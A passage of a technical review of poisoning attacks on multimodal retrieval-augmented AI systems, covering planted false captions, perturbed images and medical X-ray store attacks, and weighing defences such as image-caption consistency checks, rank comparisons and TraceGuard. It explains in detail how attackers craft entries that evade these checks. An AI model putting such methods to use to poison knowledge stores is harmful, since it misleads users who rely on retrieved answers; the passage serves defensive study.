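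The 96% is probably a little too high, because Prasad and Chakravarthi chose the best version of their model using the same validation pairs. The model was much worse at finding the false words than at detecting that a pair had been manipulated. It marked no words in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs. If a pair is flagged with no words marked, a moderator would have to work out which detail to check.

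High scores on these benchmarks can also come from shortcuts. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which introduces a Nepali and English benchmark, found that the answer could often be found from the text alone, largely because of how the pairs were made. *MultiCaption* (2026) reports that 56% of the contradictory examples in COSMOS, another widely used benchmark, contain a negation expression, so a model could learn to look for "not" or "false" without comparing anything. An attacker writing a caption for a retrieval store has no reason to include such words.

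Detectors also tend to perform poorly on news domains outside their training data, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*. A detector may therefore be less accurate on a store of product photographs or tourist pictures than it was on news, so the operator would need to test it on the store's own entries.

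### Contradictory X-rays and reports

Medical stores look like a natural use for these checks. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, present MedThreatRAG, a set of attacks on systems that answer questions about chest X-rays by retrieving similar X-rays with their reports. The attacker can't see or change the models, but can add entries through the store's regular updates. There are three kinds of attack:

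- **False text:** the attacker pairs an image with a plausible but wrong report, for example by reversing a finding.
- **False images:** an image generator trained on medical scans produces synthetic X-rays, which the attacker tunes to match many different questions.
- **Conflict between the two:** the attacker plants an X-ray and a report that contradict each other but still look related enough for the system to retrieve them.

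The main results use F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. On the IU-Xray dataset, the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 58.00 without retrieval and 79.02 with a clean store. With a mixture of poisoned text and images at the 35% level, it scored 51.36, which is worse than without retrieval. Most of the drop seems to come from the text, since poisoned text alone lowered the score to 53.73, while poisoned images alone lowered it to 67.17. On the larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, the mixed attack lowered the score from 91.45 to 74.93.

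According to the paper's abstract, F1 fell by up to 27.66%, but the drop from 79.02 to 51.36 is 27.66 points, not percent. The discussion gives the poisoned F1 score as 47.08, which is the precision. The abstract also calls the conflict attack the most damaging, but the results have rows only for text, images and a mixture, so they don't show how much harm the contradictions do by themselves.

Zuo and colleagues recommend scoring each pair for entailment and dropping those with a strong contradiction. They didn't test this or any other defence, so it isn't known whether a check would catch their entries. An embedding check would probably work poorly, because the conflict attack adjusts the image and the report to raise the similarity score between them while also pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

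A generated caption might do better, but only if the captioning model can interpret X-rays. A general model may write "a chest X-ray of an adult", which wouldn't contradict a false report of clear lungs. The defender could ask a medical model whether the right lower lung shows signs of pneumonia. However, LLaVA-Med-1.5 without retrieval answered only 75.47% of the IU-Xray questions correctly. If it did no better on the check's questions, it would get about a quarter of them wrong. The system uses retrieval partly because the model isn't reliable on its own, and a check that relies on the same model has the same problem.

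### When the description is wrong

The captions in *Sieve* are at most 20 tokens long, or roughly 15 words, so they can omit details such as the colour of a lantern room. Writing eight captions instead of one raised the average result from 32.5% to 34.0%, presumably because more descriptions cover more of the picture. Questions drawn from the stored caption help check only what it mentions, so they miss false details that appear only in the image. The Vis-Poison attack of Liang and colleagues exploits what captions leave out.

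The longer a description is, the more likely it is to include an invented detail. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 sentences that models had written about images. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences, and an older captioner, ShareGPT, in 26.6%. At GPT-5's rate, a five-sentence description would contain at least one error 29% of the time if the errors were independent. An invented detail causes a false alarm only when it conflicts with the stored caption. But for many of the models, the most common errors concerned attributes such as colour and texture, which honest captions often mention.

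The same study shows how well models can spot a false sentence about an image, which a defender needs them to do. Each model scored how well a sentence matched its image. The table gives each model's AUROC, the percent chance that it scores a correct sentence higher than an incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50.

| Model judging the sentence | ShareGPT's sentences | GPT-5's sentences | Gemini 3 Pro's sentences | Average over eight captioners |
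|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |

The stronger models are good at finding a weak captioner's mistakes, but even they do little better than chance on sentences by Gemini 3 Pro. This may be partly because Gemini favours its own writing, but none of the 21 models that Saito and colleagues tested scored above 62.2 on those sentences, so the remaining errors are probably subtle. An attacker who changes one plausible detail is trying to introduce the same kind of error.

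**Attacks on captioners.** In several of the attacks that Fares and colleagues used, the perturbation pushes the captioner's output towards a caption the attacker chose. An attacker could store that caption with the image so that the generated and stored captions match. As with encoders, keeping the choice of captioner secret may not help, since some of these attacks also work on other captioners. Fares and colleagues also asked five models about the same image and flagged it when their answers diverged. This method was right only 57% to 70% of the time, either because the perturbation affected several models at once or because the models' answers often diverge on clean images too.

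Describing every entry again is slow because each one needs at least one call to a large model. Fares and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds for a caption on one graphics card. At that speed, describing the 481,782 pairs in the store from the Poisoned-MRAG experiments would take about 27 hours, compared with two hours for the embedding check. Asking eight questions per entry would require nearly four million answers. The full *MirrorCheck* procedure takes about 15 seconds per image, or 84 days for the whole store. A faster, slightly less accurate setting takes 1.2 seconds per image, or about a week in total. An operator could avoid most of this computation by running the embedding check on everything and describing only the entries that the system retrieves. With five retrieved entries processed one at a time, the full procedure would delay the answer to a visitor's question by 75 seconds,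 and the faster setting would delay it by six.

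## Bringing in the query and the other retrieved entries

The checks described so far compare an image with its own caption. Once a user asks a question, a check can also use the question and the other entries the system retrieved for it.

### Entries that rank high on only one half

An entry has two similarity scores against a query, cos(q, v) for its image and cos(q, t) for its caption. A check can flag entries whose scores differ widely, such as the bicycle photograph with the caption about a green lantern room.

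The check should compare ranks, because CLIP scores between two texts run higher than scores between a text and an image. The genuine lighthouse photograph in the tourist office's store scores 0.30 on its image and 0.70 on its caption, and there is nothing suspicious about the difference. The operator can instead rank the entries by image score, rank them again by caption score, and compare the two positions. Here is an invented ranking for the question about the colour of the lantern room:

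| Entry | Image score (rank) | Caption score (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, caption is the file name "IMG_2041" | 0.31 (1st) | 0.08 (7th) | 6 |
| Lighthouse, true caption | 0.30 (2nd) | 0.70 (3rd) | 1 |
| Lighthouse, caption says green | 0.29 (3rd) | 0.91 (2nd) | 1 |
| A different lighthouse, true caption | 0.28 (4th) | 0.55 (4th) | 0 |
| Harbour at sunset, true caption | 0.22 (5th) | 0.40 (5th) | 0 |
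| Fish market, true caption | 0.14 (6th) | 0.15 (6th) | 0 |
| Bicycle, caption says green | 0.12 (7th) | 0.92 (1st) | 6 |

In a large store, the rule might be to flag any entry that ranks in the top five by caption but outside the top 1% by image.

The bicycle entry stands out, but so does a genuine photograph with a poor caption. The operator could avoid flagging the photograph by flagging only entries whose caption ranks higher for the query than their image does. That rule would miss a planted entry that relies on its image, such as a picture tuned to match the query and stored with unrelated text. The lighthouse with the false caption looks as normal as the genuine entry. Edemacu and Shokri's attack changes only the text and can leave a relevant image in place, so this check would often miss its entries.

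Image ranks are also noisy. *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* tested CLIP on 2,000 images, each with one statement that fitted it and one that didn't. CLIP's average scores for fitting and non-fitting statements differed by only 0.03, and the best threshold classified about 65% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained to judge relevance got about 88% right, but using it on every entry made retrieval 35 times slower.

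As a compromise, the system rescores only the 20 candidates that CLIP ranks highest, which takes 1.55 times as long as using CLIP alone. It drops candidates that score below 0.3, keeps those above 0.75 and keeps the better half of the rest, up to a fixed maximum. This raised the average relevance of the selected images by about 85%, although the same model selected and graded them. The trained model would probably reject the bicycle, but relevance scoring gives no grounds for rejecting the lighthouse photograph with the false caption, because the photograph is relevant.

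### Images that match almost any question

Comparing ranks works only if irrelevant images score low, but CLIP tends to give generic images fairly high scores for many questions. For the query "a child playing soccer", it may give a high score to any picture of a child or any soccer scene. A wide view of a seafront with boats, a lighthouse and a café could also match many visitors' questions.

The geometry of embeddings makes this possible. Suppose the system receives n queries with embeddings q₁ to qₙ, all scaled to length 1, and their average is q̄. For an image embedding v of length 1, the average score over all the queries is

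$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q_i, v) = \bar{q}\cdot v \le \|\bar{q}\|$$

The two sides are equal when v points in the same direction as q̄. Since CLIP's text embeddings lie in one region of the space, their average is well away from zero, and an image embedding that points towards that average gains similarity to most queries.

Attackers can exploit this. In one attack, Ha and colleagues used a single entry of this kind to reduce a system's accuracy to 0% across all queries. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also attack without knowing what users will ask. Their image gets the entry retrieved for many different questions, and the text stored with it contains the false information.

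One possible correction is to subtract each image's average score over past queries from its score for the current one. Suppose the seafront view scores 0.27 for the lantern room question and averages 0.26, while the lighthouse photograph scores 0.30 and averages 0.14. Subtracting leaves the seafront view with 0.01 and the lighthouse photograph with 0.16. This would expose an image that matches every query, but an image tuned to one question would have an ordinary average and pass.

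A threshold on an entry's overall similarity to the query wouldn't help much either. In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined an attack on a retriever that adds the image and caption embeddings together. The poisoned entries had an average similarity to the query of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the clean ones.

### Comparing the retrieved entries with each other

Suppose the retriever returns five entries for the lantern room question. Three are photographs of a red lantern room, one shows only the harbour, and one is a photograph edited to show a green lantern room, with a caption that also describes it as green. The edited photograph matches its caption and the question, so it passes every check that examines one entry at a time. But it contradicts the three red ones, and a model given all five entries could detect the conflict.

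IRAG, which Luo, Feng, Gu and Xia presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, is a defence that uses several retrieved references. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it examines the images, matches them with text, and handles suspect references separately, a step called hazard separation. They point out that IRAG needs multiple redundant references for each query and adds computation to every query. They also argue that defences of this type are often calibrated to particular attacks and may not transfer to new ones. They were proposing a rival defence and didn't include IRAG in their experiments, so their objections are based on its design rather than on test results.

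Any method that relies on agreement is seriously limited by its need for redundancy. If g genuine entries and p planted entries among the results answer the question, a majority vote gives the right answer only when g is greater than p. The tourist office has one photograph that shows the Port Ellery lantern room, so one planted entry ties the vote and two win it. Planted entries can also push genuine ones out of the results. If the retriever returns five entries, five planted ones with high enough scores will exclude all the genuine ones. A famous landmark with hundreds of photographs is much safer than an obscure one, but the generator needs the store most for obscure landmarks.

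### Poisoned pairs that act together

Poisoned pairs can look plausible one at a time, so Li and colleagues compare pairs across an entire training set. They argue that a few poisoned pairs in a large training set can change a model only if those pairs push it in the same direction. The poisoned pairs therefore tend to have something in common, such as a phrase or a false association, and hiding it may weaken the attack.

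TraceGuard looks for signs of this shared influence. It embeds all the images and texts with existing encoders, finds each pair's nearest neighbours, and computes six features:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar the caption is to the captions of the most similar images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | How similar the image is to the images of the most similar captions | Low |
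| Neighbour disagreement | How much the result changes between moving to similar images and then similar captions, and moving in the opposite order | High |
| Support gap | How much similarity to the nearest neighbours drops when measured in the other medium | High |
| Phrase frequency | The share of the data that contains the caption's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | The largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase | High |

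For pair i, let N(i) be the k other pairs with the most similar images. Image-to-text support is then

$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

In the attack that trained CLIP to return pictures of aeroplanes for sheep, a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours would mostly be other aeroplanes with matching captions. Its own caption is about sheep, unlike theirs, so its support is low. Deleting "sheep" from the caption would probably raise the support, and the same word would recur across the poisoned pairs.

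No single feature works for every attack, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings. The first uses support in both directions. The second takes the more suspicious of erasure gain and phrase frequency, and the third the more suspicious of erasure gain and support gap. The fourth uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the fifth takes the most suspicious of all six features. TraceGuard then counts how many rankings place each pair near the top:

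$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\{r_v(i) \ge 1 - \alpha\}$$

Here r_v(i) is the pair's percentile in ranking v, and α is the fraction of each ranking that counts as the top. An honest caption that begins with a common phrase, such as "Photo courtesy of the harbour office", might come near the top of the second and fifth rankings, because both depend on phrase frequency. An image of an aeroplane captioned as a sheep could come near the top of all five. TraceGuard uses these counts to choose a main ranking and decide where to cut it, so the operator doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned.

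TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs in the 19 attacks, along with 5.4% of the clean pairs. In 13 of the 19 cases, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data. TraceGuard failed against some attacks designed with knowledge of it, and it removed clean pairs from data that contained no poison.

Li and colleagues use TraceGuard to filter training data, so applying it to a retrieval store is an extrapolation. A single planted entry has no other planted entries to share a pattern with, but some of TraceGuard's features could still be useful. The bicycle image's nearest neighbours would be other bicycle images with captions about cycle hire, so its lighthouse caption would get little support. The false caption on a real lighthouse photograph would get plenty of support, because it differs from its neighbours' captions by only one word.

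Comparing patterns could help most against an attacker who plants several entries to win a majority, because those entries may share phrases. Five planted entries might not stand out in a store of 481,782, but they would make up 10% of the top 50 results for one question, so an operator could compute the features over those results instead. But legitimate results for the same question also share phrases, so this approach would need testing.

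### Choosing which evidence to trust

A system that finds a conflict still has to decide which evidence to use. Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, study this decision with QIMG-7, a benchmark of 110 factual questions from four datasets, covering people, events, products and processes. For each question, the generator can receive five text passages and one image with its title, caption and source page. The passages are either accurate or false, and the image is either clean or corrupted in one of seven ways. This gives 16 conditions per question, or 1,760 cases.

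The generator, GPT-4o mini in the main tests, writes three answers to each question: one from memory, one from the passages, and one from the passages and the image together. A selector then chooses between them. Field-Selector, which had the best overall score, works as follows:

1. A model reads the question, the passages, the text that comes with the image, and the three answers.
2. It rates the passages as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use.
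3. If the passages are conflicting, weak or suspicious, the system uses the answer from memory.
4. Otherwise, it follows the proposal, and uses the answer from memory if the proposal doesn't name one of the two retrieval-based answers.

The Cascaded Router, a simpler selector, first decides whether the evidence as a whole is good enough and then whether to use the image, without using the answers.

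A judge model graded the answers against accurate evidence, from 0 for unsupported to 1 for fully supported. The table gives the average scores by kind of image corruption when the passages were false as well:

| Corruption | What changes | No selector | Cascaded Router | Field-Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption flip | False caption on the original image | 0.466 | 0.733 | 0.740 |
| Entity swap | Image from a different question | 0.469 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
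| Semantic rewrite | Image edited to show something false | 0.505 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| Typography | False claim written on the image | 0.507 | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| Adversarial patch | Small patch that suggests a false concept to the encoder | 0.476 | 0.728 | 0.750 |
| Image blend | Second picture mixed into the first | 0.536 | 0.725 | 0.756 |
| Style transfer | Style of another picture applied to the image | 0.481 | 0.727 | 0.743 |

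These scores mostly reflect the false passages. With false passages and a clean image, the generator scored 0.479 without a selector, about the same as with most of the corrupted images. With accurate passages, it scored 0.904 with a clean image and 0.908 on average with corrupted ones. The generator can usually answer these questions from the passages alone, so the benchmark can't measure how much a corrupted image would matter when the answer is in the image.

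QIMG-7 also doesn't test whether a selector can detect a mismatch between an image and its caption, because none of the selectors receives the image itself. Field-Selector therefore can't check a false caption against the picture, and it can detect a false picture only through the picture's effect on the generator's answer.

Eletter and colleagues also tested TextTrust, which rates the passages without using the images. Averaged over accurate and false passages, TextTrust scored 0.800 and Field-Selector 0.816, while the generator without a selector scored 0.699. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two selectors runs from −0.006 to 0.036, so Field-Selector's extra information may have made no overall difference. Field-Selector scored higher when the passages were accurate (0.881 against 0.836), presumably because TextTrust rejected more good text.

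In step 2, Field-Selector's model also reports whether the text and image conflict, which is the closest the study comes to a consistency check. On the 50 questions from one dataset, removing this report lowered the score with false passages by 0.003, compared with 0.238 for removing the passage ratings. This result is weak evidence against consistency checks in general, because the model couldn't see the image and the final rule doesn't use the conflict report directly.

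TextTrust rejected the false passages for every question, but an attacker could write passages that are harder to reject. A model made the false passages by rewriting each passage separately and changing at least two facts in it, so the five passages for a question probably contradict one another. An attacker who plants five entries can make them all give the same answer, such as "green".

Agreement can also mislead when the sources aren't independent. One baseline, Answer-Consensus, picks whichever of the three answers is most like the other two. With false passages, it scored 0.481, slightly below the generator's average of 0.490 without a selector. Two of the three answers draw on the same false passages, so they tend to be alike, and the baseline tends to pick one of them over the answer from memory.

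The selectors' gains come mainly from ignoring the retrieved material when it looks unreliable. With false passages, Field-Selector used the model's answer from memory 98.9% of the time. This works well when the model can answer correctly from memory. GPT-4o mini scored 0.959 from memory on one dataset but only 0.634 on short biographies, and it would have no information about the lantern room at Port Ellery. The selector also needs a capable model. When Llama 3.2 Vision did both the answering and the selecting, Field-Selector lowered the score with false passages from 0.376 to 0.255.

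### When the user's picture is the altered one

Some systems let the user send a picture with the question, and an attacker may be able to tamper with that picture without changing the store. A visitor might ask about a lighthouse photograph downloaded from a website that the attacker controls. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) study this case in *HV-Attack*. They perturb the retriever's copy of the picture so that the retriever returns irrelevant material, and separately perturb the generator's copy so that the generator misreads the picture.

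The test of the attack used 5,046 questions about pictures and a store of 169,306 text passages. The attacker had full access to the retriever, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for the task. The attack lowered the retriever's top-five score, which depends on whether the passages contain the right answer, from 74.6% to 31.8%. The generator's answer score fell from 41.3% to 28.8%.

Comparing stored images with their captions can't detect this attack, because every entry is genuine. But the query now has an image and a question, which may not match each other. Suppose a visitor sends an altered lighthouse photograph and asks about the lantern room, and the retriever returns five entries about soup, which match the altered photograph but not the question. If only one retrieved entry has this mismatch, that entry is suspect, but if all five do, the problem is more likely to be in the query. This prediction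 is based on how the attack works and is untested. The mismatch would be harder to detect with a question like "When was this built?", which fits many pictures. It would also appear if a visitor attached the wrong photograph by mistake.

The operator could also run *MirrorCheck* on the user's picture itself, since Fares and colleagues designed it to detect tampered inputs. Sending the same file to the retriever and the generator might also weaken the attack, because a single perturbation would have to work against both.

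## Attacks that keep the embeddings of image, caption and query close together

Consistency checks work when an attacker has to break one match to gain another, as with the bicycle photograph whose caption answers a question about a lighthouse. An attacker who expects a check can also try to preserve the match it tests. Some attacks do this by choosing the caption carefully, and others by altering the image's pixels.

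### Choosing a caption that passes the check

Edemacu and Shokri call their attack MM-MEPA, short for multimodal metadata poisoning attack. The attacker can write captions but can't change images. The aim is a caption that is as similar as possible to the target question and still similar enough to the image:

$$\max_{t}\ \cos(q, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(v, t) \ge \tau$$

As before, q, v and t are the embeddings of the query, the image and the caption. The number τ is the lowest image-caption similarity the attacker will accept. If the operator flags pairs that score below γ, and the operator and the attacker measure similarity with the same encoder, an attacker who sets τ at γ or higher gets past the check.

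A language model proposes several captions that contain a false answer. The attack discards any that score below τ and keeps the remaining one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri assume that the attacker knows the question and its correct answer but not the retriever or the generator. A real attacker would therefore have to measure similarity with a stand-in encoder.

### How little the constraint costs

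Suppose the attacker wants to plant a false answer about the lantern room, using a photograph of the harbour in which the lighthouse is small. The photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the question. The tourist office has raised its threshold to 0.28, which already flags a good share of its unpoisoned entries.

A cosine of 0.28 is an angle of 73.7 degrees, so every caption embedding that passes lies within 73.7 degrees of the image embedding. On the sphere of all possible embeddings, these points form a cap centred on the image. The question is 75.5 degrees from the image, just outside the cap, and the nearest point inside is only 1.8 degrees from the question. In general, if s is the cosine between image and query and s is below τ, the best possible similarity between caption and query is

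$$s\tau + \sqrt{1 - s^2}\,\sqrt{1 - \tau^2}$$

With s = 0.25 and τ = 0.28 this comes to 0.9995, so the constraint barely limits the attacker. The bicycle photograph, with s = 0.12, would still allow 0.987. The office would need a threshold of 0.87 to bring the best possible caption for the harbour photograph down to 0.70, the score of the genuine lighthouse caption, but genuine image-caption pairs rarely score above 0.4 with CLIP.

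Edemacu and Shokri also replace the constraint with a second term in the objective, so that the attacker maximises cos(q, t) + λ cos(v, t), where λ sets how much the image counts. The best caption embedding then points in the direction q + λv. In the harbour example, a λ of about 0.03 is enough to meet the constraint, so the attacker can almost ignore the image.

Real sentences can't reach every point on the sphere, though. The text encoder gives embeddings only for actual text, and CLIP's text embeddings crowd into one region, away from the images. There may be no sentence 1.8 degrees from the question that also gives a false answer. Here is how three candidates for the harbour photograph might score, with invented numbers:

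| Candidate caption | Similarity to question | Similarity to image | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lantern room of the Port Ellery lighthouse is green" | 0.92 | 0.24 | Discarded |
| "Port Ellery harbour and its lighthouse with the green lantern room" | 0.84 | 0.29 | Chosen |
| "Fishing boats in a harbour below a lighthouse with a green top" | 0.58 | 0.32 | Allowed, but further from the question |

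The chosen caption is about 33 degrees from the question, so in practice the constraint weakens the attack, but not enough to stop it. With image and caption weighted equally, the poisoned entry scores 0.545 and the genuine lighthouse entry scores 0.50.

### What MM-MEPA achieved

Edemacu and Shokri tested the attack on 230 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 2,511 from WebQA, two benchmarks of questions about captioned images. For each question they planted one false caption and left the images alone. The retriever passed one entry to the generator on MMQA and two on WebQA. These are the results with BLIP-2 as the generator, in percent:

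| Benchmark and retriever | Genuine entry retrieved, clean store | Planted entry retrieved | Correct answers, clean store | Correct answers, poisoned store | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 96.5 | 40.4 | 44.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| MMQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 15.2 | 86.5 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 91.6 |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1 | 89.1 | 36.0 | 5.8 | 64.5 |
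| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5 | 94.1 | 34.5 | 4.5 | 66.7 |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7 | 11.4 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 25.4 |

A fourth retriever, FLAVA, gave results close to CLIP's. Success rates were lower in every case with LLaVA as the generator, at 37% to 73% on MMQA.

The abstract's headline figure of 91% comes from SigLIP on MMQA. Before any attack, that retriever found the right image for only 15.2% of the questions, so it was barely working. SigLIP usually retrieves at least as well as CLIP, so a fault in the set-up is likely. On WebQA, it was just as poor at finding genuine entries, but it also hardly ever found the planted ones. For a working retriever, 37% to 53% is a fairer summary of the MMQA results.

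The WebQA results are more worrying because having a genuine entry alongside the planted one seems to have helped very little, whereas it weakened the attack by Ha and colleagues. With OpenCLIP, the two retrieved results included the planted entry for 94.1% of questions and a genuine entry for 64.8%, so the generator must have received both for at least 58.9%. It still answered only 4.5% of all questions correctly.

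Accidental word matches only partly explain why some success rates exceed the share of questions for which the retriever returned the planted entry. Edemacu and Shokri also seem to have left out 28 of the 230 MMQA questions when they calculated success. The success rates on MMQA all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 202, and several can't be whole numbers out of 230. If they did leave out 28, the 91.6% stands for 185 successes, which is compatible with the retriever returning the planted entry for 199 questions.

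With CLIP and BLIP-2, there were 101 successes but only 93 retrievals, so at least eight answers matched a planted caption that the generator never saw. Short answers such as "white" or "a woman" will sometimes appear in a planted caption by chance. On WebQA with SigLIP, chance matches may make up more than half of the successes. Counting matches in answers from the clean store would have shown how many to subtract. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of harm. With CLIP and BLIP-2, it was 13.5 points on MMQA and 30.2 on WebQA.

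### The test of the consistency check

To see whether a consistency check would catch these entries, Edemacu and Shokri computed the similarity of the image that answers each question to its original caption and to the planted one. When they plotted the scores for all four retrievers on both benchmarks, the two distributions overlapped almost completely. They conclude that simple checks of this kind don't work against the attack.

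The conclusion is probably right, but they didn't run a filter. If honest and planted entries had identical score distributions, any threshold would flag the same share of each, so one that flagged 5% of honest entries would catch only 5% of planted ones. But distributions that look nearly the same on a plot can still differ in the low tail, where a threshold would sit. Reporting the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate, as Ha and colleagues do for their own attack, would settle the question. An appendix marks 0.2 as a detection threshold and shows that the average honest caption scores well above it, but it uses that one cutoff for four encoders with different scales instead of tuning one for each.

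In MM-MEPA, the attacker can rewrite the caption of an existing entry. If the store keeps old versions, the operator can score both captions against the same image, which removes the variation between easy and difficult pictures. This comparison is lost when the scores are pooled. When Hessel and colleagues swapped one noun phrase in a caption, CLIP usually scored the true caption higher. It would presumably do worse against captions selected to score well, and many legitimate edits would lower the score too.

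### Moving the picture towards the question

An attacker who controls the image can change its embedding. Before the attacks on retrieval, Tingwei Zhang, Jha and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) that a perturbation can bring the embedding of an image or a sound close to that of almost any text the attacker chooses. A photo of a bicycle can therefore still look like a bicycle to a person while its embedding matches a sentence about a lighthouse.

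Attacks on retrieval differ mainly in which queries they aim at. *Collisio*, an attack on image search by Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, in *Poison once, fool many*, has an objective that makes the pattern clear. Let Q be a set of query embeddings, x the original picture, δ the change to its pixels and f the image encoder. Dividing their objective by the number of queries, which doesn't change the best picture, gives

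$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(q, f(x + \delta)\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. With ε = 4/255, no colour value can change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

As with images that match almost any question, the best direction is that of the average query in Q, so the attack aims at the centre of Q. If Q holds a single question, the centre is that question. In Collisio, Q holds different phrasings of one request. PoisonedEye's broader version aims at the centre of a class, such as one type of scene, and the global attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* aims at the centre of all queries.

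The wider the range of queries a poisoned image targets, the lower the best average score it can reach. If the queries in a large set have an average cosine of ρ with one another, that best average is about √ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.81 for phrasings of one question, 0.64 for questions about one class and 0.36 for all questions, the best averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A limited perturbation may not reach these values, but genuine photographs score only about 0.3 when text queries search for images with CLIP, so an attacker can fall well short and still outscore them. The modality gap keeps the scores of genuine images low, but a perturbed image's embedding can lie closer to the text embeddings.

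### One question

In Poisoned-MRAG, renamed MRAG-Corrupter in a later version, each query consists of an image and a question, and the retriever compares this pair with each entry's combined image and caption. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 98% after planting five entries for a target query in a store of 481,782 entries.

In the dirty-label form, the attacker could pair the exact image from the target query, which matches itself perfectly, with a text that gives the false answer. In the clean-label form, the attacker starts with an image that fits the false caption and perturbs it so that the retriever ranks it higher for the target query. The perturbation moves the image's embedding towards that of the query image and away from what the image visibly shows, so it could even lower the image-caption score, although the caption still fits what a person sees.

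Liu, Lai and colleagues later repeated the clean-label attack on questions from InfoSeek, using a retriever that adds the image and caption embeddings. Without a defence, a planted entry ranked first for every query, but the generator gave the attacker's answer for only 60% of them.

The local attack by Ha and colleagues also targets one question, and plants false information in both the image and the caption. Their check comparing images with captions caught none of these entries, so the planted images matched their captions better than many unpoisoned pairs do.

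### Many phrasings of one question

An attacker rarely knows exactly how a user will word a question. False captions still work well when the wording changes, because a caption that answers a question is close in meaning to most ways of asking it. When Edemacu and Shokri reworded every question after planting the captions, the share of MMQA questions for which CLIP returned the planted entry rose from 40.4% to 40.9%, and the success rate with BLIP-2 fell only from 50.0% to 48.5%.

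A perturbed image has no such meaning to fall back on, and Lazzaro and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used Flickr30k and COCO, where people had written about five captions for each photograph. One caption served as the phrasing known to the attacker and the others as the users' searches. The attacker's picture was a random, unrelated image from the same dataset. The table shows how often it ranked first among 1,000 Flickr30k images, in percent, with ε at 4/255:

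| Encoder | Search uses the known phrasing | Search uses another phrasing | Another phrasing, best version of Collisio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 100.0 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| CLIP (convolutional network) | 99.8 | 89.4 | 95.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 85.2 | 31.0 | 38.6 |

With CLIP, an attack aimed at a single phrasing of the query also works for most other phrasings. Attacks on BLIP-2 transfer much less well. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 aligns images and texts more tightly, so small differences in wording lead to larger differences between embeddings. Doubling the pixel limit raised the attack's success rate on BLIP-2 for other phrasings from 31.0% to 49.0%, and Collisio's extra phrasings added about 12 percentage points more.

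Extra phrasings made by swapping in synonyms had almost no effect, and those rewritten by a language model helped slightly. Captions of the images that the system returned for the known phrasing worked best, but the attacker must be able to use the system first to get them.

With BLIP-2 on Flickr30k, adding 15 captions of the top search result lowered the rate to 24.3%, from 31.0% with no extra phrasings, which contradicts the claim by Lazzaro and colleagues that adding phrasings always helps. A likely reason is that all 15 captions describe one particular photograph, so the centre of Q moves towards its details and away from what the user asked. Their headline comparison favours the attacker because a store of 1,000 images has few genuine competitors for any search, but it also favours the defender because independently written captions differ more than paraphrases of a question usually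 do.

### A whole class, or every question

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first attacks one target query with a single planted entry, then extends the attack to a whole class of queries. For the tourist office, the class might be every question that comes with a photograph of a lighthouse. The calculation with √ρ shows why the centre of a class is a good place for a planted entry. If photographs of lighthouses have an average cosine of 0.64 with one another, an ordinary lighthouse entry scores about 0.64 against a visitor's picture of a different lighthouse, while an entry at the centre scores about 0.80. Only a photograph of the same lighthouse, or a very similar one, is likely to score higher.

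Liu, Lai and colleagues ran the class version against a pool of about two million image-text pairs, again with the retriever that adds the two embeddings. They took the classes from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. When they planted one entry per class, that entry ranked first for 82.3% of queries, and the generator gave the attacker's answer for 81.2%. For ImageNet classes, the figures were 71.4% and 62.7%.

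Planting ten entries instead of one on Places365 left the first-place rate unchanged at 82.3%. If all ten are aimed at the same centre, they will all miss the same unusual queries. Extra entries therefore add little chance of being retrieved, though an attacker might still use them to outnumber the genuine ones.

The global attack by Ha and colleagues aims to stop the system from answering properly at all, so it doesn't need a believable false answer to each question. It also works when captions count towards the score. In Liu, Lai and colleagues' tests on WebQA, the planted entry ranked first for 73% of queries and in the top three for 94%, and 87% of answers were what the attacker intended. Yang and colleagues' attack on medical stores has a similarly wide target.

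### Which comparisons still expose a planted entry

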